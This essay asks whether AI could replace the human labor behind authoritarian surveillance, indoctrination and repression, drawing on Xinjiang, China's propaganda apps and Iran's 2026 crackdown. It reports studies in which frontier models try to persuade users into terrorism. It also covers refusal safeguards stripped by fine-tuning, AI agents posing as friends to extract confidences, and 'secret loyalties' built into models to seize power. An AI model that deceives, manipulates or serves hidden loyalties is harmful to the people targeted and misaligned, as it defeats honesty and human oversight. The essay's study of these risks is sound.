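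Officials had to investigate each name. If two officials spent four hours on each person, that week's list alone would have kept about 4,900 officials busy full time. The work was often frustrating because some of the people had moved away or died, and others had phones registered under false names or were using someone else's identity papers. The party committee complained of mediocre work and ordered officials to enter homes, question people and investigate thoroughly. It told them to get help from the police, from visiting work teams and from groups of ten households that kept watch together.

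The government also sent large numbers of cadres to stay in families' homes, where they could observe what no device recorded. Even the platform's data depended partly on human labor. ICIJ, the journalists' organization that published the leak, reported that officials collected some of it by searching people without warrants.

The visits did little to protect innocent people. The four outcomes account for all but 419 of those flagged, so officials cleared at most 2%. The Irish Times' *China Cables* likewise concluded that the authorities considered almost everyone flagged worth detaining or interning. It is much more likely that officials treated the flag as proof, or were afraid to let anyone go, than that the software was right about 98% of the people it flagged.

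One woman's case suggests how crude the flags could be. According to a Human Rights Watch account republished by IFEX, officials detained a "Ms. T" for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance systems using public sources and found that this was typical of the IJOP, which collects data with advanced technology but uses simple rules to single people out for detention.

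A language model that could follow those calls might have recognized them as ordinary family conversation. That may not have helped Ms. T, since the police questioned her specifically about having a sister abroad. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to accept many false positives to avoid missing anyone. Officials with those incentives might use a more accurate system to find additional suspects without releasing any of the old ones.

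### The arithmetic of false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no improvement in AI can give a government precise control over a whole population. They start from the premise that real opponents are rare. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a threat, and a system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people. In a population of a million, there are 100 threats, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent people, or 9,999, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

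If an investigator needs ten hours to check each alarm, checking the false ones takes about 100,000 hours, or a year's work for 50 people. The same system applied to all 1.4 billion people in China would produce 14 million false alarms, enough to occupy 70,000 investigators for a year. That is more than two-thirds of Pei's estimate of the staff of the whole domestic security branch of the police.

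When a government requires less evidence before flagging someone, it catches more real threats but also flags and angers more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They think it leads governments to tighten control and then suddenly loosen it, as China did when it abandoned its COVID restrictions in December 2022.

COVID is a weak example of the dilemma. The color-coded health app that determined who could travel put some people in quarantine by mistake, but most of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them traveling to a protest. The officials targeted the people they meant to, so this was an abuse of the system rather than a prediction error.

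The government also gets much better results when it starts with people it already suspects. Suppose a watch list covers 1% of the population and includes half of the real threats. Running the same system on the list would produce about 50 true alarms and 100 false ones. The government would miss the other 50 threats, but it would have only 150 alarms to investigate. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for identifying known people and for sorting leads before humans review them. They object to using it to search a whole population for people nobody yet suspects.

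### Would better AI help?

The number of false alarms depends on the error rate as well as on how rare the threats are. If a better system wrongly flagged 1 innocent person in 100,000, a million people would yield only ten false alarms. This weakens Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events.

A government could get much of this benefit without a better system by running a second check on everyone it flags. Suppose the second check is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the first's. It confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Investigators then have about 200 cases instead of more than 10,000, and roughly half are real. Because the second check covers only about 10,000 people, the government can afford to spend far more on each of them.

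The two checks' errors would probably be correlated. If both use the same messages, they may well misclassify the same sarcastic remarks. The table shows the results for a population of a million under different assumptions.

| Checks | Real threats flagged, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 9,999 |
| Two checks that always make the same errors | 99 | 9,999 |
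| Two checks, where a tenth of false alarms fool both automatically | 98 | 1,090 |
| Two checks with independent errors | 98 | 100 |
| Two checks with independent errors, where half the threats leave no trace in the data | 49 | 100 |

Even in the third case, the second check removes almost nine-tenths of the false alarms, so better AI can help. To make the two checks' errors more independent, a government would need different kinds of evidence, such as bank records, travel history or a report from someone who knows the suspect. Running another model on the same text would help much less.

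The last row is a more serious problem for the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people change their behavior once they know what a system looks for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or stop discussing things electronically. Further checks can remove false alarms, but they can't find people who leave nothing to check. This part of the argument holds up well. Better AI overcomes this problem only to the extent that it can find traces people don't know they are leaving.

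Still, hiding makes it harder for people to recruit strangers or organize a large protest at short notice, because they can't safely use phones. A government that mainly wants to prevent mass movements might be satisfied with this, even if it never finds the small groups that remain.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that officials distort the data. Officials hide trouble to seem in control or exaggerate it to seem vigilant, and companies oversell their software. A model reading messages directly would bypass some of the local reports. But officials would still decide what to do about its alarms, and in Xinjiang they seem to have confirmed nearly every alarm.

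It is also uncertain how much false alarms would hurt a government. They waste investigators' time, and innocent people who get into trouble anyway may conclude there is no point in obeying. But Pan thinks a backlash is likely only when surveillance harms a large share of the population, and the system in the example wrongly flags 1% of people, which may not be enough. Roberts added that a more accurate system might cause less anger and so strengthen the government. A few false alarms may even aid deterrence by reminding everyone else that the government is watching.

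### What informants hear

The Stasi's informants listened in pubs and at family parties, where conversations still leave no record if nobody has a phone nearby. An informant also notices who looks uncomfortable, knows which friend always exaggerates, and can ask a man who complains about the government whether he plans to act. The man's messages may show that he is angry but not what he intends to do.

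Online, AI could ask such questions itself. An AI agent could join a chat group under a false name, make friends and wait for someone to confide. The romance-scam experiment and Gausen's study suggest that it would be good at this, and a government could cheaply run far more such agents than the 4,000 or so informants the Stasi had for infiltration. Dissidents would probably respond by admitting only people they had met in person, which would keep the agents out but slow their groups' growth.

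Some people may confide in an AI of their own accord, partly because they expect it to be discreet. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night could reveal as much of their private thoughts to it as to a close friend, and the state would not have to recruit an informant. China's rules for generative AI services include identity verification, as Anastasopoulos and Lian note, so the authorities could connect a conversation to a named person. Such surveillance would work only as long as users trusted the chatbot, and many of them would presumably become more careful after a few well-known arrests.

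AI could also reduce the number of human informants a government needs. By summarizing millions of posts, a language model could do much of the reporting on the public mood that China's general informants do, though only for opinions people are willing to write down. East Germany had about 11,000 informants for every million people, partly because the Stasi couldn't know in advance whom it would want to hear about. If two automated checks narrowed a million people to 200 suspects, assigning five informants to each would require only 1,000 informants. Those informants would also provide independent evidence, which another model reading the same messages could not.

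The police would have to find most of those informants after the alarm, among the suspect's own friends and colleagues, and then vet and recruit them. That could take weeks, which is too slow to stop a protest planned for Saturday. Nobody would be watching people who had never written anything suspicious.

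## Does cheaper persuasion get people's attention?

A chatbot can argue with someone only if that person opens the chat and reads the replies. Most participants in the persuasion experiments did so because researchers paid them. Outside the laboratory, persuaders would have to win people's attention. Jennifer Pan regards attention as the constraint, however cheap information becomes. Pan told Truex that in a real election, candidates and parties would all use these tools to compete for the same attention, and doubted that the experimental effects would show up in turnout or votes.

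For a rough idea of the effect of such competition, suppose that in the first section's model, ten rival movements share the 20 million hours a year that the public will spend listening to any of them. If all ten multiply their speakers by 1,000, each still gets 2 million hours on average. At 200 hours per attempt and a 5% success rate, each wins 500 converts a year, as many as 1,000 human handlers won in the original example. The first movement to adopt AI might take some of its rivals' listeners, but only until they caught up.

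People may also start to discount what they read. Pan pointed out that social media users already fill the comments under a post with guesses that AI made it. Pan also mentioned a theoretical economics paper predicting that even a fully rational person learns less when they can't tell which sources to trust. That would make all persuasion harder, including honest persuasion.

Molly Roberts said that whoever controls a popular chatbot can get around the competition for attention, because users come to it with questions. A few companies make the best models, and people increasingly go to those models for answers, much as they once relied on a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT, and most people there will then use DeepSeek or another domestic model, which has to follow the government's censorship rules. Pan agreed that this could give whoever controls the models "a lot of sway."

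So Pan's argument about rivals is much weaker where a government can stop those rivals from reaching the same people. Pan offered one reason for optimism about China. Its companies release many of their models for anyone to download and modify, and people with the skills can retrain them to remove some of the political restrictions, though most people will presumably just use the companies' apps.

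### Messages nobody asked for

China's government was posting on a huge scale long before it could use language models. Its undercover commenters are known as the "50-cent party," after a rumor that they earned half a yuan per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that the rumor was wrong. The paper analyzes 43,757 posts that commenters reported writing, taken from the leaked emails of a propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. From these it estimates that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. That estimate could easily be far off because it extrapolates from one district to all of China.

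Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. They cheered for China, celebrated the party's revolutionary history and avoided controversy, and they tended to appear in coordinated bursts. King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to distract people from anything that might lead to collective action. Distraction requires much less of a reader than conversion does. However, the content and timing of the posts are evidence only of the government's aim, and readers may have ignored the posts.

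At two minutes each, the 448 million posts would take only about 15 million hours a year, or the full-time work of 7,500 people. Earlier estimates of the number of commenters ran from 250,000 to 2 million, so most commenters must have posted only occasionally. At the price assumed earlier, $25 per million tokens, a language model could write the same number of 50-token posts for about $560,000 a year. Roberts thinks governments have already largely stopped writing such posts by hand. But the saving is small for a country like China, and automating the writing doesn't make anyone more likely to read the posts.

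Several AI-assisted campaigns have come to light since then. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents suggesting that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that wrote comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. People were already arguing about this, and joining an existing argument is one easy way to look for an audience.

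The best-documented Chinese case suggests that persuasion with AI can attract very little attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations." These operations involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. One of them tried to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. The YouTube videos that OpenAI's investigators found from it had at most four views each, and most of the tweets they found got no response. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views. The investigators probably missed some posts, because the operators reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

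The same OpenAI document describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets weren't identical, but the follower counts seem to explain the gap much better than the writing does. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had already told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased the volume of content but did not solve the main problem of distribution.

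In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign whose operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. We don't know how many of those followers read the articles, but OpenAI judged that campaigns that planted stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

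AI may have helped with this second method in a way that easily produced comments did not. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that ChatGPT made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. If an editor or moderator controls access to an audience, better writing can win attention that an operation couldn't get by writing more.

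Russia has had more success using people who already have followers. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Patrick Warren discuss their study of 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. A campaign called Storm-1516 invented the stories and spread them through social media influencers. The researchers could measure the reach of one story by counting posts that contained both "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier", because hardly anyone had mentioned the two together before it appeared. On average, a story made up about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release.

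That much attention is the best evidence here against the view that propaganda campaigns mostly go unnoticed. But the 11 stories were well documented, so they may have been among the campaign's more successful ones, and the count presumably includes people who were debunking them. Linvill and Warren think the campaign aimed to change what people talk about, whatever they believe. A week of gossip about jewelry is also much less exposure than the 200 hours of listening in the first section's model.

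View counts may not be a reliable measure of success either. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the views on fabricated videos before the US midterm elections. However, OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and it might never notice a successful one. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion, even though AI can increase their quantity and improve their quality.

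An organization can also buy attention with ads and have a chatbot talk to the people who respond. One Cambodian scam network paid for ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and staff later took over to get the money. The scammers' records, which OpenAI could not verify, suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Buying ads works for fraud because each victim may pay thousands of dollars. A sect or party would need another source of advertising money, at least until its converts started donating.

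### Chatbots people open themselves

Voluntary use adds up to far more hours than any of these campaigns. ChatGPT has over 1 billion weekly users, as the first section noted, but most don't spend long on it. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard reported in September 2025 that about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If writing a message and reading the reply takes a minute, the average user spends about 22 hours a year on ChatGPT and would take about nine years to reach 200 hours. Only about 2% of the messages concerned relationships, personal reflection, games or role-play, while about a quarter were requests for information.

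Companion chatbots take up much more of their users' time. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, had 20 million monthly users who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. At that rate, a user would reach 200 hours in a little over five months. A recruit who stayed for the Unification Church's full three weeks, at 14 waking hours a day, spent 294 hours there. The average Character.AI user would take about eight months to spend that long on the app.

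If all 20 million users kept this up every day, they would spend about 9 billion hours a year on the app. The true figure is probably much lower, since such averages often leave out people who didn't open the app that day. Character.AI also stopped allowing open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. But even a quarter of 9 billion hours would be more than the 2 billion needed from the first section's 10 million listeners. So people are already willing to spend enough time talking to chatbots for large-scale indoctrination.

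People use Character.AI for stories, romance and jokes, and they can choose another character if one becomes tiresome. An operator that kept steering these conversations toward a doctrine would probably lose many of its users to a competitor. It could steer them less often, but if 5% of the conversation dealt with the doctrine, 200 hours of chat would include only ten hours of persuasion. This might still be worthwhile, because the character could wait for a suitable moment to bring up the doctrine.

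A general chatbot could influence people through its answers to ordinary questions, without preaching. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that this differs from news media in two ways. People watch the news and then do something else, whereas an AI assistant may help with their work, personal decisions and casual questions all day. And if a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can point this out, but nobody else sees what a chatbot tells someone. If many people rely on a few similar models, their opinions may converge on the views those models' answers favor.

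Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also acknowledge that the opposite could happen. A chatbot trained to please its users may agree with what each of them already thinks, which would be useless to a government that wants everyone to believe the same thing. The government could order the company to train this out, though that would make the product somewhat worse. Citizens might also learn to allow for the chatbot's bias. Truex said in the interview that his unpublished research on the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave him the impression that Chinese readers know it is propaganda and correct for it.

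Controlling a popular chatbot is therefore probably more like controlling a textbook or a television channel than employing millions of recruiters. It might shift many people's opinions slightly, but converting them would take much more of their attention.

Outsiders can sometimes reach a chatbot's users without controlling the model. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Roberts told Truex that Russia has been putting up websites in the hope that AI companies will collect them as training data. A propagandist who gets a false claim into a chatbot's answers doesn't need to find followers, but the claim reaches only people who ask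 about the subject.

### Lessons people have to attend

Schools, workplaces and prisons can make people show up. In January 2019, the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department released an app called Xuexi Qiangguo (roughly, "study to make the country strong"). Users earned points for reading articles, watching videos and passing quizzes, many of them about Xi Jinping's speeches and ideas. That April, The New York Times reported that some employers ranked workers by their points or demanded daily screenshots of their scores. State media said the app had more than 100 million registered users.

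If each of them had spent half an hour a day on it, the app would have taken up about 18 billion hours a year, nine times what the first section's example needed. It would also have used very little labor, since software delivered the lessons and kept score.

But programmers soon shared scripts that opened the articles, scrolled through them and played the videos automatically. Some later versions answered the quizzes too. Other users left a video playing while they did something else. The app could measure how long a page was open, but not whether anyone was reading it, and employers who wanted high scores had little reason to check how their staff got them. Nobody knows what share of the points came from cheating, so the 18 billion hours is only an upper limit for that level of use.

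This is a general problem with compelled attention. A supervisor can require what is easy to observe, such as attendance, time on a page or a correct answer, but can't see the effort of weighing an argument or connecting it to one's own life. Someone who resents the lesson will do just enough to avoid punishment. The study groups Whyte described had much the same weakness, even with a cadre in the room.

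Compulsion can still have some effect, however. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even if they gave it little thought. China's politics textbooks also shifted some students' opinions, perhaps partly because students had to learn the material well enough to write about it in exams, rather than just attend class. But students can learn the official answer without believing it.

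AI could make compulsory lessons more demanding. An AI tutor can ask students to explain a point in their own words, detect when they repeat a slogan and keep asking until they give a real answer. The prisoners in a Chinese group cell did this to each other for most of the day. A language model could do it for every student in a country at once, for about a dollar an hour per student by the earlier estimate.

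Governments have started to develop chatbot projects that could be used for indoctrination. The Financial Times reported in May 2024 that a research institute under China's internet regulator had developed a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought, initially for use within the institute. In December 2025, El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a plan to provide xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a tutor to more than a million public school students over two years. The announced purpose was ordinary education, but a government that puts one company's tutor in every school could later ask the company to change what the tutor teaches about politics. We can't tell from either case whether an AI tutor instills a doctrine better than a teacher does.

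Students could also do what the app's users did and have another chatbot write their answers. A school can prevent this by making them talk to the tutor in a classroom without their phones, though they could still say things they didn't believe. An adult would have to be in the room, but one adult could supervise 30 students, which would still take much less labor than giving each student a human tutor.

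A government may gain something even from lessons that persuade nobody. The political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed students at one Chinese university and reported in 2015 that those more familiar with the content of their political education were not more satisfied with the system of government. But they were more likely to think the government was strong, and less willing to take part in dissent. This was a correlation, so the lessons may not have caused these attitudes. Huang's explanation was that a government shows its power by making everyone sit through its propaganda.

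## What would still need physical force and obedient people?

Lifton called the environment Vincent's captors created "milieu control," meaning control of everything a person sees, hears, reads, writes and says. He thought it was the most basic feature of thought reform. At its most complete, it also affected how people talked to themselves, since someone who never hears other views and can't voice them may gradually stop considering them.

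Lifton defined milieu control as the control of communication, but in a prison it depended on physical control of the prisoner. Vincent could not leave the cell, see his family or sleep when he wanted to, and he could hardly feed himself while his hands were chained. AI could replace the cellmates' arguments, but that would not replace the physical control.

### What software can do without guards

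Software can handle the communication part of milieu control fairly well, by filtering what people read and blocking their messages. It can also impose some punishments. The Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women* describes Nazer, an Iranian app that police and civilians use to report women with uncovered hair in vehicles. The system automatically warns the vehicle's owner, who may be fined or temporarily lose the vehicle, though someone still has to tow it away. China's government said that by the end of 2018 it had stopped people on blacklists from buying plane tickets 17.5 million times. Many of those people had ignored court judgments.

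These penalties withhold things people need, such as a ticket or a bank transfer. They can keep most people from traveling far, but a person without a ticket can still walk to a friend's house and talk. A government that wants to stop a married couple from discussing its doctrine at dinner has to remove one of them from the home.

Holding people takes a lot of labor. Suppose a prison keeps one guard on duty around the clock for every 50 prisoners. That takes 8,760 guard hours a year, or about 175 per prisoner. By the earlier estimate, officials running a Chinese group cell spent another 20 to 320 hours a year on each prisoner. If AI took over all of the officials' work, the prison would still need every guard, but it would save between 10% and 65% of the staff time of guards and officials combined.

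At the same ratio, a state would need almost 900,000 full-time guards to hold the first section's 10 million listeners for a year. But at Vincent's pace of sixteen hours a day, 200 hours of study takes about 12 or 13 days. If each person stayed just that long, with arrivals spread over the year, around 340,000 would be inside at any time, and 30,000 guards could hold them. A large state could employ that many. It is less clear that two weeks would achieve anything, since years in a group cell often didn't.

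Machines may eventually do more of the guarding. In 2012, South Korea tested three robots in a prison in Pohang. They were supposed to patrol the corridors and alert officers to unusual behavior, not restrain anyone. Many police departments in the United States fly drones, mostly to look at a scene before officers arrive. In Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot that an officer steered. The closest case to robots taking prisoners may be from July 2025, when a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present. People operated those machines remotely, and soldiers took charge of the prisoners when they reached the Ukrainian lines. With robots like these, applying force still requires people, but fewer of them, and they can be farther away.

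### Iran in January 2026

Iran had a good deal of automated surveillance when mass protests broke out on December 28, 2025. After the 2022 protests, it had installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that many women kept breaking it, and that the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in the streets in all 31 provinces.

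At first, security forces in the major cities mostly fired shotgun pellets, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran protests*. They used live ammunition mainly in smaller cities where protesters had raided government buildings. On January 8 the government shut down the internet, and its forces killed thousands of people that day and the next, according to Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran?* (2026). The shooters included the Revolutionary Guards, their Basij militia, the police and plainclothes agents. Amnesty verified videos of them firing from streets and from the roofs of houses, mosques and police stations. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) also puts the death toll in the thousands. It describes a 22-year-old who, according to a friend, had stopped on the sidewalk to watch a protest when men in black uniforms began firing. Reuters could not verify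 the friend's account.

Nobody knows how many people died, partly because of the internet shutdown. Iran's National Security Council put the toll at 3,117, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iran's January 2026 Crackdown* (2026). The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) reported 6,479 confirmed deaths by January 30, with another 17,091 under review. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll may have exceeded 30,000. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN mission concluded in September that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces," including at least 221 children, and had arbitrarily detained tens of thousands.

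The killing ended the protests, at least for a while. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* counts only one protest between January 14 and January 28. Amnesty International noted that the protesters' grievances and demands remained, so the government had regained control without persuading them.

Surveillance was more useful to the Iranian government after it had crushed the protests. CircleID's *Iran Expands Digital Dragnet After Crushing Protests* reports that officials used phone locations, facial recognition and intercepted online activity to list suspected protesters. Some people received texts saying that the authorities had recorded their "presence at illegal gatherings." Police also used drones to identify people who chanted slogans from inside their homes, according to Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*. Corbinian Ruckerbauer of the think tank interface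 argues that facial recognition makes repression cheaper because the authorities can identify demonstrators remotely instead of relying on a large police presence (interview summarized in interface's *Iran's Use of Facial Recognition Software to Repress the Opposition*, 2026). That seems right about finding people, but the authorities still need officers to arrest and question them.

The cameras may still have discouraged smaller protests for years, though nobody can count protests that didn't happen. Cameras should help least against a mass uprising, because someone in a crowd of a million has less reason to think the police will come for them in particular. Once the threat of being identified no longer kept people at home, the government needed thousands of armed men willing to shoot.

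### Why rulers need willing hands

Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, wrote about this need in the mid-sixteenth century, in an essay usually called the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and borrows the rest from his subjects. In his account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand hold offices under the six hundred. If all these people stopped serving, he argued, the tyrant would fall without anyone using force.

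The philosopher David Hume made a narrower version of the argument in 1741. Because the governed always outnumber their governors, he wrote, governors have "nothing to support them but opinion." He allowed that a Roman emperor might force unarmed subjects to act against their will, but said the emperor had to lead his own guards through their opinions. Hume's version is more useful here because it requires only that the people with weapons can decide for themselves whether to obey, not that the whole population withdraws its consent.

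The usual example is Leipzig, where about 70,000 people marched on October 9, 1989. The East German authorities had thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready, and a local newspaper had printed a militia commander's threat to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Some militiamen stayed away. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in a public appeal for calm. Local commanders could not get a clear decision from Berlin and pulled their men back. Nobody fired, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month.

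Leipzig shows that local officials and commanders were able to hesitate, and that their hesitation affected the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the men disobeyed orders, because historians have not found an order to shoot that night, and the crowd was much larger than the police had prepared for.

In Beijing that same spring, Xu Qinxian, the general in charge of the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into the capital to enforce martial law. The army replaced him, a military court sent him to prison for five years, and other officers carried out the massacre. In Iran, enough men obeyed to kill thousands of people in two days. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the regime also used foreign Shia militias, whose members presumably had fewer friends and relatives in the crowds. So the need for people who will obey does limit rulers, but not reliably, and rulers have long known how to work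 around it.

### What changes if AI takes those jobs

In the January 2026 essay that Truex quotes, Amodei worries that AI would remove this limit altogether. Humans "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be," he writes, and "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits." The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools he has in mind: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda personalized to each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy. The weapons correspond to Hume's guards, and the propaganda would replace people like Vincent's instructors, whom Hume didn't consider.

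Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power. She told Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon now requires a great many people to cooperate, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be." She expects this limit to disappear as AI becomes able to do those people's work. AI could also replace the journalists, judges and civil servants who now obstruct such projects.

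On this view, the labor that indoctrination and repression required protected people because it was expensive and because the workers had consciences. Each extra functionary was another person who might refuse, leak or defect. As a rough illustration, suppose a secret plan needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 people it is 37%, and with ten it is 90%.

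One leaker can expose a plan, but a government can probably still clear a square if a fifth of its soldiers refuse to shoot. A soldier who sees others lower their rifles is more likely to do the same, which makes outcomes more extreme. Sometimes almost everyone obeys, as in Iran, and sometimes so many refuse that the operation fails.

People who carried out indoctrination probably worked half-heartedly, as the KGB's reluctant interrogators did, more often than they openly refused. This did not always help the targets, but a bored cadre who just waits for a meeting to end gives ten people an evening of relative peace, whereas a chatbot would not ease off out of boredom.

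### Would an AI system refuse?

One reply to Amodei and Hadshar is that AI may refuse too, since companies train their models to turn down harmful requests. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, tested whether models refuse when asked to persuade. The researchers instructed a model to persuade a user of each of 600 statements, in six categories ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. A second model played the user, who began by disagreeing, and a third judged whether the first had tried to persuade. The test measures whether a model is willing to try, not whether it would convince a real person.

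Many models attempted harmful persuasion when asked. Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to talk a simulated user into joining the terrorist group ISIS. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, made an attempt in around 30% of the most harmful cases. The same models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but their developers had apparently paid less attention to requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

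Newer results are better for two of the three companies tested. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for plainly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time, compared with 35% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was still 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from their instructions, and it fell to about 25% when they set the model to reason for longer. All three companies have released newer models since, and Gemini's results changed so much between versions that these figures may be a poor guide to current models. They do show that a company can train a model to refuse such requests, but that it may not try or may not succeed.

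Those low rates are for terrorism, torture and the like, and most official doctrine looks far more respectable. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories. A request to teach a ruling party's version of history would probably be refused even less often. A model may also not be told what it is being used for. Vincent's interpreter could see the chains, but an AI tutor in a prison might receive only a lesson plan and a student's answers.

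A government can also pick a model that doesn't refuse. In a small project, *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, Begmuratov tested four models that anyone can download and found that they argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. People can also remove the safeguards from some models, sometimes by accident. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that a small model became much more willing to argue for conspiracy theories after further training on harmless persuasion. Refusal by the leading companies' models might therefore hold back a sect with few technical skills, but it seems unlikely to stop a state that can run its own models.

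A thousand copies of one model, given the same instructions, behave more like one person than like a thousand functionaries. If the model refuses, the whole operation may stop at once, but if it complies, there is no dissenting copy to leak the plan. The operator can also test in advance whether the model will refuse, which no commander can do with soldiers.

### Technicians, soldiers and trust

People would still have to keep the machines running. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that when a government needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war, fewer people can constrain it by refusing. But it concedes that autonomous forces will still depend on supply chains, maintenance and organization. In La Boétie's terms, AI might remove most of the six thousand and leave the six hundred. A smaller group is easier to pay well and to watch. But each member could do more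 damage by refusing, since an engineer with access to the main system might be able to shut down work that once took thousands of people.

How far AI could replace obedient people depends more on robots than on chatbots. If a government automated all the talking and reading but still needed people to make arrests and guard prisoners, it would keep most of the officials who hurt people face to face. They are probably the most likely to balk at orders. The instructors and censors it could replace have less reason to balk, because their work is less violent.

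Rulers may also hesitate to give AI control of weapons. Hadshar warns that the head of an AI company could build "secret loyalties" into its models and use them to take control of a government's systems. A dictator who buys AI from someone else has the same reason to worry. The legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are just as likely as democratic ones to lose control of the AI they adopt, though the argument is mostly theoretical. A dictator who took these warnings seriously would want experts to inspect the system and would have to trust those experts.

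Dictators have never been able to trust their guards completely either. Soldiers sometimes murdered the Roman emperors Hume wrote about. A ruler who fears that his army might not fire and that someone else might control his machines could reasonably keep some of both, so that each could check the other. Some soldiers could then still refuse orders, though the ruler would need them less.
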